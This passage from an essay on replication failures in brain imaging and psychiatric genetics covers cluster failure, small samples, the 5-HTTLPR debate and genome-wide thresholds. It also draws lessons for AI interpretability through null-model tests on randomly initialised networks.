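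Some of the criticised researchers objected strongly. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a title that refers to the original name of Vul's article. They argued that the studies had drawn their conclusions from a whole-brain test, with a threshold meant to control false positives, and had reported the correlations only to describe the voxels that passed. On their account, the correlations are real, though the reported values may be somewhat too high.

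The reply is right about whether a link exists, provided the threshold was strict enough, but it doesn't justify the reported size of the correlation. If the true correlation in some voxel is 0.4, a study of 16 people will detect it at the 0.001 threshold only when noise raises the observed value to at least 0.74, nearly double the true value. A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. This matters in research on personality or illness, where a correlation of 0.8 might be useful for predicting something about an individual but one of 0.4 usually would not.

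### Cluster failure

Researchers who did correct for multiple comparisons mostly tested clusters of voxels, because the Bonferroni threshold is so strict that it misses real effects. They first chose a cluster-defining threshold, usually p < 0.01 or p < 0.001, and discarded every voxel that failed it. Surviving voxels that touched each other formed clusters. The software then calculated how large a cluster noise alone was likely to produce, and reported only the clusters that were larger. This is sensible because two adjacent voxels are less likely to pass by chance than one, but it works only if the software correctly calculates the size of clusters that noise produces.

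For over two decades nobody had checked this thoroughly on real scans. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, suggested that this was because of the cost of scanning, and that researchers had relied on simulated noise instead. By then, laboratories had begun to share their data, and the final version of the study, *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), used scans of 499 healthy people resting with no task to do. The team invented tasks afterwards, for example 30 seconds of activity followed by 30 seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had performed them, so any response the analysis found was a false positive. They also tested for differences between two groups drawn at random from the same healthy population. They ran three million such analyses with the three most popular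 packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and counted how often at least one significant cluster appeared, which should have been in 5 per cent of analyses.

According to Thomas Nichols's summary in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the false-positive rate was often 50 per cent or more with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001, it was much lower but almost always above 5 per cent. The packages' tests of single voxels were valid, though often too strict. These tests include the type of correction that had removed the false activity from the salmon's brain scan.

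Many researchers used a rule of thumb instead of calculating a cluster size, accepting any cluster of at least ten voxels that each passed a significance threshold of 0.001. Ten ordinary voxels occupy 80 cubic millimetres, so by volume the salmon's cluster would have barely qualified. In the 2015 version of their paper, Eklund and colleagues found that this rule gave a false positive in 50 to 90 per cent of analyses with all but one of the software functions they tried.

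The main fault was that the packages assumed the similarity between noise in two voxels declines with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, which soon drops to almost nothing. In real scans the similarity declined much more slowly, so noise formed large clusters more often than the calculation allowed for. Looser thresholds probably did so much worse because they produce larger clusters. The packages also wrongly assumed that noise was equally smooth throughout the brain.

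A permutation test avoids both assumptions. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles people between them many times, notes the largest cluster after each shuffle, and judges the real clusters against those sizes. This kept false positives at about 5 per cent in comparisons between groups. Tests on a single group, which need a different kind of shuffling, sometimes still gave the wrong rate. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) traced that problem to artefacts such as the signal from a large vein, which appears in the same place in everybody.

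Some critics of *Cluster failure* doubted that a resting brain is a proper null model. Others pointed out that every volunteer had been given the same imaginary timetable, so a shared reaction to something in the scanner might have looked like a response to the task. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues gave each volunteer a different random timetable, and the error rates were no better. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests fail only with a loose cluster-defining threshold, and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known it, but 0.01 was the default in FSL, and most researchers evidently kept their software's default. In a sample of 480 studies that Nichols used, 53 of the 68 run with FSL had a threshold of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of the 298 run with SPM, where the default was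 0.001.

The developers of AFNI (2017) complained that the most quoted error rate, "up to 70%", was a poor summary of the results. They thought the bug in their own program, which the press had emphasized, had made little difference. They agreed that the Gaussian assumption was the bigger flaw and that all three packages shared it.

*Cluster failure* also implied that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, roughly the whole literature, and newspapers repeated that number. Nichols regretted this within weeks and posted a rough estimate of how many papers were affected on the NISOx blog. About 80 per cent of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59 per cent of those corrected for multiple comparisons, 79 per cent of those used clusters, and 24 per cent of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. That leaves about 3,600. The journal at first declined to print a correction,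 on the grounds that it concerned interpretation, not fact, but published *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* (2016) in August. In 2018 the team revised its estimate to 2,500 papers out of 23,000.

Even those papers are not all wrong, because a strong effect would survive a better test. In the same calculation, Nichols found, without looking for it, that about 13,000 papers had used no correction at all. The error demonstrated by the salmon study was therefore probably several times more common than the one that made headlines.

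### A random language model in the scanner

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis produces an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. The earlier tests of saliency maps and SAEs on random networks are examples, and the paper adds a small one of its own.

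They took BERT, an older language model from Google, replaced its weights with random ones and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. They then tested every direction for correlation with the labels and marked those with a p-value below 0.05, deliberately not correcting for the number of tests. Some directions met this threshold even though the network had never learned anything about films or English. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the labels better than chance.

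These two results have different causes. The correlations arose by chance across many comparisons, as in the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues call this the easy case and expect a standard correction to remove the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss because its success is not due to chance. Like the part-of-speech probes of the late 2010s, it can use the distinct patterns that even a random network produces for different words. It does much better than guessing, so correcting for multiple comparisons will not remove the effect, but it may do no better than it would on a random network.

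The proposed test therefore compares the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole procedure on B copies of the network with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if three of 100 copies score at least as high, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the p-value can still fall below 0.05, but only if none of them scores that high.

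Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. In a small Pythia model, they used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's table of word representations, which comes before its layers, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the random copies was clear. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the table, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

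A larger experiment might well find a difference for sentiment, since the probes had only 1,000 sentences and their accuracy did rise relative to the random copies in later layers. Méloux and colleagues also point out that a layer can fail the test and still contain the information, since much of it may come from the words themselves. The test measures what training added. Other null models can be used to measure other things. The geography experiment, for example, kept the learned word table to show what the later layers contributed.

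Interpretability researchers can get null models more easily than brain imagers could. Brain imagers needed hundreds of volunteers and a culture of data sharing before they could test their methods on realistic noise, and then they had to argue about whether a resting brain was really a null model. For a neural network, some null models, such as a copy with one block of layers randomised, require at most one extra run of the model.

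Comparisons with random networks can't address every kind of failure, and Méloux and colleagues separate four. One is estimation error, which covers results that change with the dataset, the settings or the random starting point, as well as missing corrections like the one in the salmon study. Circular analysis and faulty cluster sizes also fit best in this category, which is why brain imagers could fix these two problems and the missing corrections with better statistics. Another is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly, for example if a researcher allows only simple linear features and the network doesn't use them. A third is a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as treating a successful probe as proof that the network computes a concept. The random BERT combines this mismatch with estimation error, and comparisons with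 random networks address much of that combined problem.

The remaining failure is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider it the deepest of the four. Two circuits could each score higher than every random network and still be contradictory explanations of how the trained network works.

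## Did brain imaging mature after its corrections?

Brain imaging matured in part. Stricter thresholds and better cluster tests made it rarer for noise to pass as brain activity, but from 2013 onwards researchers kept finding problems that no threshold could solve. Many studies were too small, and many measurements changed from one session to the next. These problems did a great deal of harm to research on how people's brains differ, but little to maps of what their brains have in common.

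### Studies too small for their questions

A study's power depends on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows. For *Power failure* (2013), Button and colleagues estimated it from 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. They treated each pooled effect as the true one and calculated the power of the 730 individual studies to detect it. The median was 21 per cent. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* gives the median for neuroimaging as 8 per cent, barely above the usual false-positive rate of 5 per cent. At that power, if 10 per cent of tested effects are real, the PPV (the share of significant results that are true) is only about 0.15.

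Power varies widely around the medians. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and found several distinct groups, with large differences in power between subfields. Power was extremely low in studies from meta-analyses that had found no effect. This is almost true by definition, because a study can't have good power to detect an effect that doesn't exist, however many people take part. The 21 per cent figure therefore mixes small studies of real effects with studies of effects that probably don't exist, so it is a poor guide to any particular line of research.

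### Stable averages, unstable individuals

Early fMRI researchers mostly wanted to know what the average brain does. They developed tasks that reliably activate a chosen region, such as looking at emotional faces, which activates the amygdala. Later researchers used the same tasks to compare people, reasoning that someone with a stronger amygdala response might be more sensitive to threat, and perhaps more prone to anxiety. Such comparisons work only if a person who responds strongly today also responds strongly next month.

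Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, checked whether this was so. They used the intraclass correlation, which for two scanning sessions is

ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B is a measure of how much people differ from each other and E of how much the results vary for reasons other than lasting differences between people. If everyone's position stays the same across sessions, E is zero and the ICC is 1. If people differ no more than noise would make them, it is 0.

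Elliott and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 56 articles and about a thousand people. In studies that reported every intraclass correlation (ICC, a measure of reliability) they calculated, the average was 0.397, conventionally rated "poor". Studies that reported only the ICCs above some minimum averaged 0.705, so circular analysis had affected even research on reliability. Elliott and colleagues also analysed 11 common tasks that 65 people had performed twice, a few months apart. ICCs in the regions the tasks were meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

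The tasks' success with groups helps explain this. If a task produces nearly the same response in everybody, B is small, and even a little noise lowers the ICC. People's behaviour on a task can be much more consistent than their measured brain activity. In *The YOUth cohort study*, performance on a task that required people to hold back a response had an ICC of 0.85, but brain activity during the task had an average ICC of 0.44 or 0.52, depending on which conditions the researchers compared.

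Low reliability limits the correlations a study can expect to find, as in the personality studies that Vul and colleagues questioned. With an ICC of 0.397 for the scan and a reliability of 0.8 for a questionnaire, even a perfect correlation between brain and trait would be observed as only about 0.56, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.17. A study of 20 people is very unlikely to detect a correlation that small.

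### Seventy teams, one dataset

Different researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same scans. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risk. The teams tested nine hypotheses fixed in advance, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably.

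The teams' statistical maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Some teams had very similar maps at an intermediate stage but still reached opposite conclusions, as one would expect when a slight difference can move a value across the threshold for a "yes". When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the teams' results, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. They also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report a significant result. The researchers overestimated the number, including those who had worked with the data.

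The pooled result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the teams were right. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible versions of an analysis, assumes that all of them are correct. If every version shares a mistake, they will all give the same wrong answer. All three leading software packages, for example, had shared the Gaussian assumption about noise for years.

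### Fifty thousand brains

The largest correction concerned brain-wide association studies, which look for links between ordinary differences in people's brains and their cognitive ability or psychiatric symptoms. Earlier studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. To estimate the true size of these correlations, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, combined scans of about 50,000 people from three datasets: American children aged 9 and 10, young adults in the Human Connectome Project, and older adults in the UK Biobank.

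Their main analysis used 3,928 of the children, whose scans had passed strict checks for head movement. They measured the thickness of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and functional connectivity (how closely activity in pairs of brain regions rose and fell together at rest). They then correlated each measurement with 41 characteristics, which produced about 11 million correlations. The median was 0.01, ignoring sign, and only the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that held up in a separate group of children was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people.

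Chance can produce much larger correlations in small samples. With 25 people, about the median for a neuroimaging study, the 99 per cent confidence interval extended 0.52 either side of the estimated correlation. Two such studies could find opposite relationships between the same brain measurement and the same trait. Marek and colleagues drew many smaller samples from their data to see how often a finding would replicate in another sample of the same size. With fewer than 500 people the rate was about 5 per cent, and with nearly 2,000 it was only 25 per cent. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) argues that estimates made by resampling a large dataset can be biased, so the replication rates are less certain than the finding that the correlations are tiny.

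Correcting for multiple comparisons made replication less likely, because a stricter threshold selects more exaggerated correlations. The correction that had removed false activity from the dead salmon's brain scan therefore could not fix these studies. Better measurement alone would not have been enough either. Cortical thickness has a reliability above 0.96, yet it generally predicted traits less well than functional connectivity did.

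### Stronger effects instead of bigger samples

Marek and colleagues had also tried multivariate prediction, in which a model combines measurements from the whole brain to predict a trait. It worked better than single measurements, with a correlation of up to 0.39 between predicted and actual scores. But the correlation averaged 0.46 in the people used to build the models and only 0.17 in new people.

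In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) objected that the 0.46 was not a valid estimate, because Marek and colleagues had tested each model on the same people they had trained it on. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the trait scores among the participants, leaving nothing to learn, this kind of test still produced correlations of about 0.5. They recommended cross-validation, which removed the inflation. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly train the model on part of the sample and test it on the rest.

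Spisak and colleagues were right about that, but their evidence that smaller samples are enough is more limited. They predicted six characteristics from functional connectivity, and five of the predictions replicated with samples of 75 to 500 people. One of the five was age, which they had included for reference. The participants were all young adults with long, high-quality scans from a single scanner, and Spisak and colleagues warned against generalising too far. The predictions were also modest, with an average correlation of about 0.2. A later study of the brain's wiring, *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, found that 21 of 58 associations replicated when the first sample had at most 425 people, and that associations with stable traits replicated much better than those with passing states.

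Researchers can also design studies to make effects easier to detect. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, examined 63 datasets and found much larger standardised effects of age on brain volume in studies that scanned the same people more than once. Recruiting more people at the extremes of age also helped. Both methods increase the variation that researchers want to explain relative to other variation, without changing the biology. Kang and colleagues note that age is usually more strongly related to the brain than behaviour is, so the savings in the table are unlikely to carry over in full to depression or personality.

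| What the researchers are looking for | People needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting or replicating it |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.06 with one brain measurement, corrected threshold (Marek and colleagues) | 9,500 |
| The same correlation, uncorrected threshold of 0.05 (Marek and colleagues) | 2,200 |
| Model that explains 1 per cent of the differences in a trait (Spisak and colleagues) | 801 |
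| Model that explains 2 per cent (Spisak and colleagues) | 399 |
| Cognitive ability, predicted from high-quality scans (Spisak and colleagues) | 75 to 100 |
| Effect of age on grey matter, most people near the average age (Kang and colleagues) | about 200 |
| The same effect, most people at the extremes of age (Kang and colleagues) | under 100 |

Longer scans can partly make up for having fewer people. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, modelled the accuracy of predictions for 76 characteristics in nine datasets. In their model, part of the uncertainty shrinks as the number of people rises, and the rest shrinks as the total scan time across all of them rises. At first, doubling the scan time per person is almost as good as doubling the number of people, but eventually only more people will help. For example,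 a model trained on 200 people with 14-minute scans predicted cognitive ability with a correlation of 0.33. Raising the number of people to 700 increased this to 0.45, while raising the scan time to 58 minutes increased it to 0.40. Because recruiting each person also costs money, scans of about 30 minutes were the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, costing 22 per cent less on average than 10-minute scans. Marek was a co-author, and by then the two sides of the dispute disagreed mainly about how far good design could reduce the number of people needed.

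The best results come from comparing the same person's brain activity at different times. Spisak and colleagues cite a model of physical pain that other researchers trained on only 20 people. The model had a reliability of 0.84 and showed very large effects in more than 600 new people from 20 independent studies. It predicts changes in a person's state, which are much larger and easier to produce in a scanner than the differences between one person's usual brain activity and another's.

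### What an active region can't tell us

Even a perfectly measured brain response can lead to a bad conclusion. Researchers often use reverse inference, which means inferring volunteers' mental state from activity in a region that other studies have linked to that state. If the amygdala responds to a political advertisement, for instance, they might conclude that the advertisement caused fear. The original studies showed that frightened people tend to have an active amygdala, but the conclusion requires that people with an active amygdala tend to be frightened.

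Suppose one experiment in ten causes fear, and a region is active in 80 per cent of those experiments and 30 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 experiments, the region will be active in 8 that cause fear and 27 that do not. So only 8 of the 35 experiments in which the region is active, or about 23 per cent, cause fear. The calculation is the same as for the PPV, but here the "false positives" are real activity. A bigger sample or a stricter threshold will make researchers more certain that the region was active, but will not change the 23 per cent.

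Brain activity is stronger evidence of fear only when the signal is more specific to fear. A model trained on patterns across the whole brain may be more specific than a single region, but researchers have to test it on many other mental states, and it may still respond to one they never tried. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when they name an SAE feature after the texts that activate it most and later treat its activity as evidence that the named concept is present.

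### How far the reforms went

Correction for multiple comparisons is now common in neuroimaging, according to Marek and colleagues. Researchers also share scans through the public archive OpenNeuro and statistical maps through another, NeuroVault, as *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* describes. Sharing has made new kinds of checks possible. For example, in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released the results of 24 typical analyses of the same 1,080 people so that others could study which analysis choices change the outcome.

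Standard preprocessing, the cleaning and alignment of scans before the statistical tests, has spread through free software. It removes some of the variation between teams, but the 70 teams could use preprocessed scans and they still disagreed.

Sample sizes changed least. A few enormous cohorts now exist, but the median study on OpenNeuro in September 2021 had 23 participants. One reason is that an hour of scanning costs about $1,000. Small samples also remain adequate for many purposes. Marek and colleagues found that averaging 25 people gives an accurate picture of how the typical brain is organised, and that scanning one person many times can map that person's brain precisely. The median therefore doesn't measure how many researchers still use small samples for questions that need thousands of people. Some of the large cohorts compromised on scan time instead, with scans of only about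 ten minutes, which Ooi and colleagues consider a poor use of money.

### A verdict for each kind of study

Brain imaging has matured as a way to map the functions that people share. Its main findings on perception, movement and the brain's large networks replicate, and surgeons use maps of individual patients' brains to plan operations near areas for language or movement. The pain model's success suggests that predicting changes within a person can become equally dependable, but one success isn't enough to establish the approach.

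Brain imaging research on cognitive ability has regained some credibility. Links between cognitive ability and the brain replicate in large samples, or in smaller ones with very good data, but they are too weak to predict an individual's ability with much accuracy.

The small-sample literature on personality and psychiatric symptoms did not hold up when tested. The programme has survived because many of its researchers moved to larger cohorts and better designs. They may still find links, and *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* declines to conclude from a failed replication that none exist. So far, this work has contributed little to psychiatric care, and Elliott and colleagues judge the common task measures unsuitable for predicting who will become ill. Inferring a mental state from a single active region is no more justified than it was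 before the reforms, because none of them addressed that problem.

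## Why did candidate genes fail while genetics flourished?

Small samples did even more damage in psychiatric genetics than in brain imaging, but geneticists recovered more fully. In the 1990s they began to study a few genes that seemed likely to affect the risk of depression, and almost none of their findings held up in later studies. Geneticists have since found hundreds of associations with depression by searching the whole genome instead of guessing which genes mattered.

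### Choosing a gene by its story

A human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and a genetic variant is a place where the sequence differs between people. Twin studies suggest that inherited differences account for about 37 per cent of the variation in people's liability to depression, so some variants must affect it. Because measuring variants was expensive in the 1990s, researchers picked one with a plausible biological role and tested it in a few hundred people. This was called the candidate-gene method.

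The serotonin transporter gene seemed a very plausible candidate for influencing depression. Its protein carries serotonin, a chemical messenger, back into nerve cells, and common antidepressants block that protein. A variant called 5-HTTLPR lies in the stretch of DNA that controls how active the gene is. It comes in short and long versions, and the short version makes the gene less active. The variant was also common and physically large, which made it easy to measure with the technology of the time.

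Early comparisons of depressed and healthy people gave inconsistent results. In *Influence of life stress on depression*, Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003) proposed that the short version of the serotonin transporter gene harms only people under stress. They analysed 847 people at age 26 from a New Zealand study that had followed about a thousand children from early childhood. They counted the stressful events, such as losing a job or a home, that each person had experienced since turning 21, and assessed who had been depressed in the past year.

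The variant alone made no difference, but stressful events predicted depressive symptoms more strongly in people with at least one short version (p = 0.02 for the interaction). Among people with four or more stressful events, 33 per cent of those with a short version had become depressed, compared with 17 per cent of those with two long versions. The second group contained only 29 people, so 17 per cent means about five cases, and five more would have removed the difference.

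Caspi and colleagues did more checking than most. They repeated the analysis with depression at 18 and 21, before the stressful events, and the interaction disappeared, as it should if stress comes first. Friends' and relatives' reports of depression gave a similar result to the participants' own. Caspi and colleagues also cited supporting evidence from experiments on mice and monkeys and from human brain scans, and warned against discussing clinical uses until someone had replicated the finding.

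### Seven meta-analyses

By July 2018 other publications had cited the 2003 article more than 8,000 times. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the illness's biology, reports that over 1,500 candidate-gene studies of depression have covered more than 200 genes. Many of the studies reported significant results. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) reviewed 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, with a median sample of 345 people. They found that 96 per cent of the new interactions were significant, but only 27 per cent of the attempts to replicate an earlier one were. The failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the effects were real.

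Pooled analyses of the studies disagreed about whether 5-HTTLPR interacts with stress. Teams led by Munafò and Risch found no interaction, while teams led by Karg, Sharpley and Bleys found one. Culverhouse and colleagues (2018) then found none in *Collaborative meta-Analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, but *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) again reported one. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means the variant does not change the effect of stress. Most of the figures come from *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, and *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*.

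| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress |
|---|---|---|
| Munafò and colleagues, 2009 | 5 studies | Not found |
| Risch and colleagues, 2009 | 14 studies, 14,250 people | Not found (odds ratio 1.01) |
| Karg and colleagues, 2011 | 54 studies, 40,749 people | Found |
| Sharpley and colleagues, 2014 | 81 studies, 55,269 people | Found (p = 0.0000009) |
| Bleys and colleagues, 2018 | 51 studies, 51,449 people | Found (odds ratio 1.18) |
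| Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018 | 31 datasets, 38,802 people | Not found (odds ratio 1.05) |
| *Time moderates the interplay*, 2022 | 22 studies, 27,383 people | Found (odds ratio 1.14) |

The teams disagreed in large part because they combined the evidence in different ways. Sharpley's team, for example, combined p-values from separate studies. If researchers tend to publish the analyses that worked, this method accumulates chance findings, and a tiny combined p-value shows only that the published results are not a random sample of what studies would find if there were no effect.

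Risch's team went back to the original data where it could, reanalyzing 10,943 people according to NIH, the American medical research agency. The team applied the 2003 definitions to everyone and found that stressful events strongly predicted depression but the variant did not. Risch told Medscape (2009) that the team had included studies whether or not they claimed to have replicated the original. Culverhouse and colleagues went further by publishing their plan in advance, inviting groups with unpublished data to take part, and running new analyses on every dataset. These two results deserve more weight than the larger totals in some of the other rows.

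### Eighteen famous genes against the rest

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the most popular candidate genes for depression together. In the literature from 1991 to 2016, they found 18 genes that had been studied at least ten times. The serotonin transporter gene featured in about 38 per cent of the studies. For 16 of the genes, researchers had mostly studied one variant. Border's team registered its main analysis plan in advance and used data on 621,214 people from the UK Biobank and a large psychiatric consortium. Each analysis included between 62,138 and 443,264 people.

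The researchers tested the old hypotheses leniently. They used eight measures of depression and five of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. When they corrected for multiple testing, they counted only the number of variants, not the many ways they tested each one. Standard equipment does not measure 5-HTTLPR, so they inferred people's versions from neighbouring DNA, which was accurate at least 92 per cent of the time when they checked it.

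Only one of the 16 variants, in the gene COMT, had a significant effect of its own. Each copy of one version lowered a score for current symptoms by 1.7 per cent. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take more than 100,000 people. With over 120 tests at the significance threshold, chance would produce about 0.4 significant results on average, so one is not surprising. None of the interactions with adversity was significant. Childhood abuse multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66, but 5-HTTLPR did not noticeably change that effect.

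Border and colleagues also found that the 18 famous candidate genes, as a group, were no more strongly associated with depression than the other genes in the genome. This comparison works like running an interpretability method on a random network, since the other genes show how much association to expect without the biological hypothesis. One gene, DRD2, did pass a strict test in the consortium's data, though not in the UK Biobank.

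Reasoning from biology did sometimes pick out the right genes. Two candidate variants for type 2 diabetes, in the genes PPARG and KCNJ11, held up in later genome-wide studies, and both genes encode targets of diabetes drugs. The argument for those genes was much like the argument for the serotonin transporter, so nobody could tell from such arguments alone which candidates would hold up.

### The argument about measuring stress

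Moffitt and Caspi (2014), in *Bias in a protocol for a meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, had already objected to the way large studies measured stress. They were replying to Culverhouse's published plan, five years before Border's results, but their objections apply to both. Depression can cause stressful events, such as divorce. A study that asks whether someone has ever been depressed, and ever been under stress, can't show which came first. Moffitt and Caspi added that people asked to remember their past fail to report at least half of all cases of depression, so many people in the "healthy" group have been ill.

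They also defended small studies. Face-to-face interviews are more accurate than postal or online questionnaires but cost more, so the studies with the best measurements tend to have the fewest people. Culverhouse's plan excluded any study with fewer than 300 participants. Moffitt and Caspi argued that a large sample can make up for unreliable measurements but not for invalid ones. *Daily stress reactivity and serotonin transporter gene (5-HTTLPR) variation* cites a review that found the interaction only where investigators had assessed stress themselves, through interviews or records.

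These are sensible objections, and later evidence answers most of them. Culverhouse's plan included a separate analysis of the datasets that could establish whether stress came before depression, and Moffitt and Caspi welcomed this. *The serotonin theory of depression* lists variations from that project, and none was significant. Border and colleagues simulated very bad measurement, in which a coin toss decided half the diagnoses and half the records of trauma. They would still almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people has a 50% chance of finding.

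A coin toss adds random error, however, and Moffitt and Caspi were also worried about systematic error. Depressed people may remember more abuse than others do, for example. But anyone who blames the measurements has to explain why measurements good enough to show a large effect of childhood abuse would completely hide the interaction.

Some researchers have kept looking for the interaction. Ancelin and Ryan (2017), in *5-HTTLPR × stress hypothesis*, praised the Culverhouse analysis but asked whether the debate was over. The 2022 meta-analysis found an interaction with chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43) and none with acute stress (1.01). This difference may be worth testing in new data, but researchers could divide the studies in many other ways, and dividing them does not remove any selective reporting they share. Culverhouse and colleagues concluded that if the interaction exists, it must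 be modest and limited to particular situations.

*Genome-wide stress sensitivity moderates the stress-depression relationship in a nationally representative sample* (2021) replaced the single variant with a score based on many variants and reported that the score did change the effect of stress. The paper presents this result as support for the 2003 article, but it supports only the general idea that some people inherit a greater sensitivity to stress, which Caspi and colleagues had taken from earlier work, and not their claim about 5-HTTLPR. Both that claim and the candidate-gene programme in depression research failed. An expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning the method, and large genome-wide studies have mostly replaced it.

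### One true variant in 100,000

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests many variants across the genome for association with a trait, without selecting them on a biological hypothesis. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, nearly all of its significant findings would be false. Pollanen puts the prior probability that a variant in such a scan matters at about 1 in 100,000, so a scan of a million independent variants would include about ten that matter. With power of 0.8, the scan would detect eight of them, but about 50,000 of the others would also come out significant. The PPV, the share of significant findings that are true, would be 8 in about 50,000, or 0.02 per cent.

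Geneticists instead use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. At this threshold, the expected number of false positives in the whole scan is 0.05. If power is still 0.8, the PPV is 8/8.05, or about 99 per cent. Pollanen calculates that at this threshold and power, a field can reach a PPV of 95 per cent even if only one in 840,000 of its hypotheses is true.

The threshold is a Bonferroni correction, like the one for voxels in a brain scan, and equals 0.05 divided by a million tests. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas, who both later worked on the 2009 meta-analysis, suggested it in 1996, before anyone could run a genome-wide scan. They imagined testing five variants in each of 100,000 genes, then a common estimate of the number of human genes, and counted two versions of each variant. Their assumptions were rough, but the total was about right. People have around ten million common variants, but neighbouring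 variants usually pass from parent to child together, so testing one largely tests the others. In 2008 Itsik Pe'er and colleagues estimated that testing all the common variants in people of European ancestry amounts to roughly a million independent tests. Studies of populations of African ancestry need a somewhat stricter threshold, because the blocks of DNA inherited together are shorter in those populations.

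A stricter threshold lowers power unless the sample grows. But keeping power at 0.8 with a threshold a million times stricter takes only about five times as many people.

Candidate-gene researchers would have claimed a higher prior because they had chosen their variants for good reasons. If their knowledge had made a variant a thousand times more likely to matter, the prior would have been 1 in 100. With power of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.05, the PPV would still have been only 14 per cent. Border's comparison with ordinary genes suggests that their knowledge helped far less than that.

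Interpretability researchers can't copy the genome-wide threshold directly, because it depends on knowing how many hypotheses there are. Geneticists can list the variants in a genome and estimate how many independent tests they represent. Nobody has a similar list of the possible explanations for a network's behaviour. A researcher who names a feature or a circuit has usually chosen among an unknown number of alternatives, and the name appeals partly because it makes sense, as the serotonin story did.

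### Searching the whole genome

Genome-wide studies became practical in the mid-2000s. The international HapMap project had catalogued common variants and recorded which neighbouring ones tend to occur together. Manufacturers then produced arrays, small chips that measure several hundred thousand variants in a DNA sample at once, and researchers could use these patterns to infer millions more. Arrays became cheap enough to test tens of thousands of people, and teams measured much the same variants, so they could combine their results.

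The new method also found no depression genes at first. In 2013 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, which pools data from research groups around the world, compared 9,240 people who had depression with a similar number who didn't. No variant passed the threshold in both the main analysis and the follow-up. The consortium kept the method and collected more data, partly because a 2009 schizophrenia study had shown that thousands of variants, none convincing individually, could together help predict who had the illness.

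| Illness | Year | People with the illness | Associations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 2011 | 9,394 | 7 |
| Schizophrenia | 2014 | 36,989 | 108 |
| Schizophrenia | 2022 | 76,755 | 287 |
| Depression | 2013 | 9,240 | 0 |
| Depression | 2018 | 135,458 | 44 |
| Depression | 2019 | 246,363 | 102 |
| Depression | 2025 | 688,808 | 697 |

The table gives the number of people with the illness in each main analysis by the consortium and its partners. Some analyses counted variants and others counted regions of the genome, so those counts are not perfectly comparable, but this difference is far too small to explain their growth.

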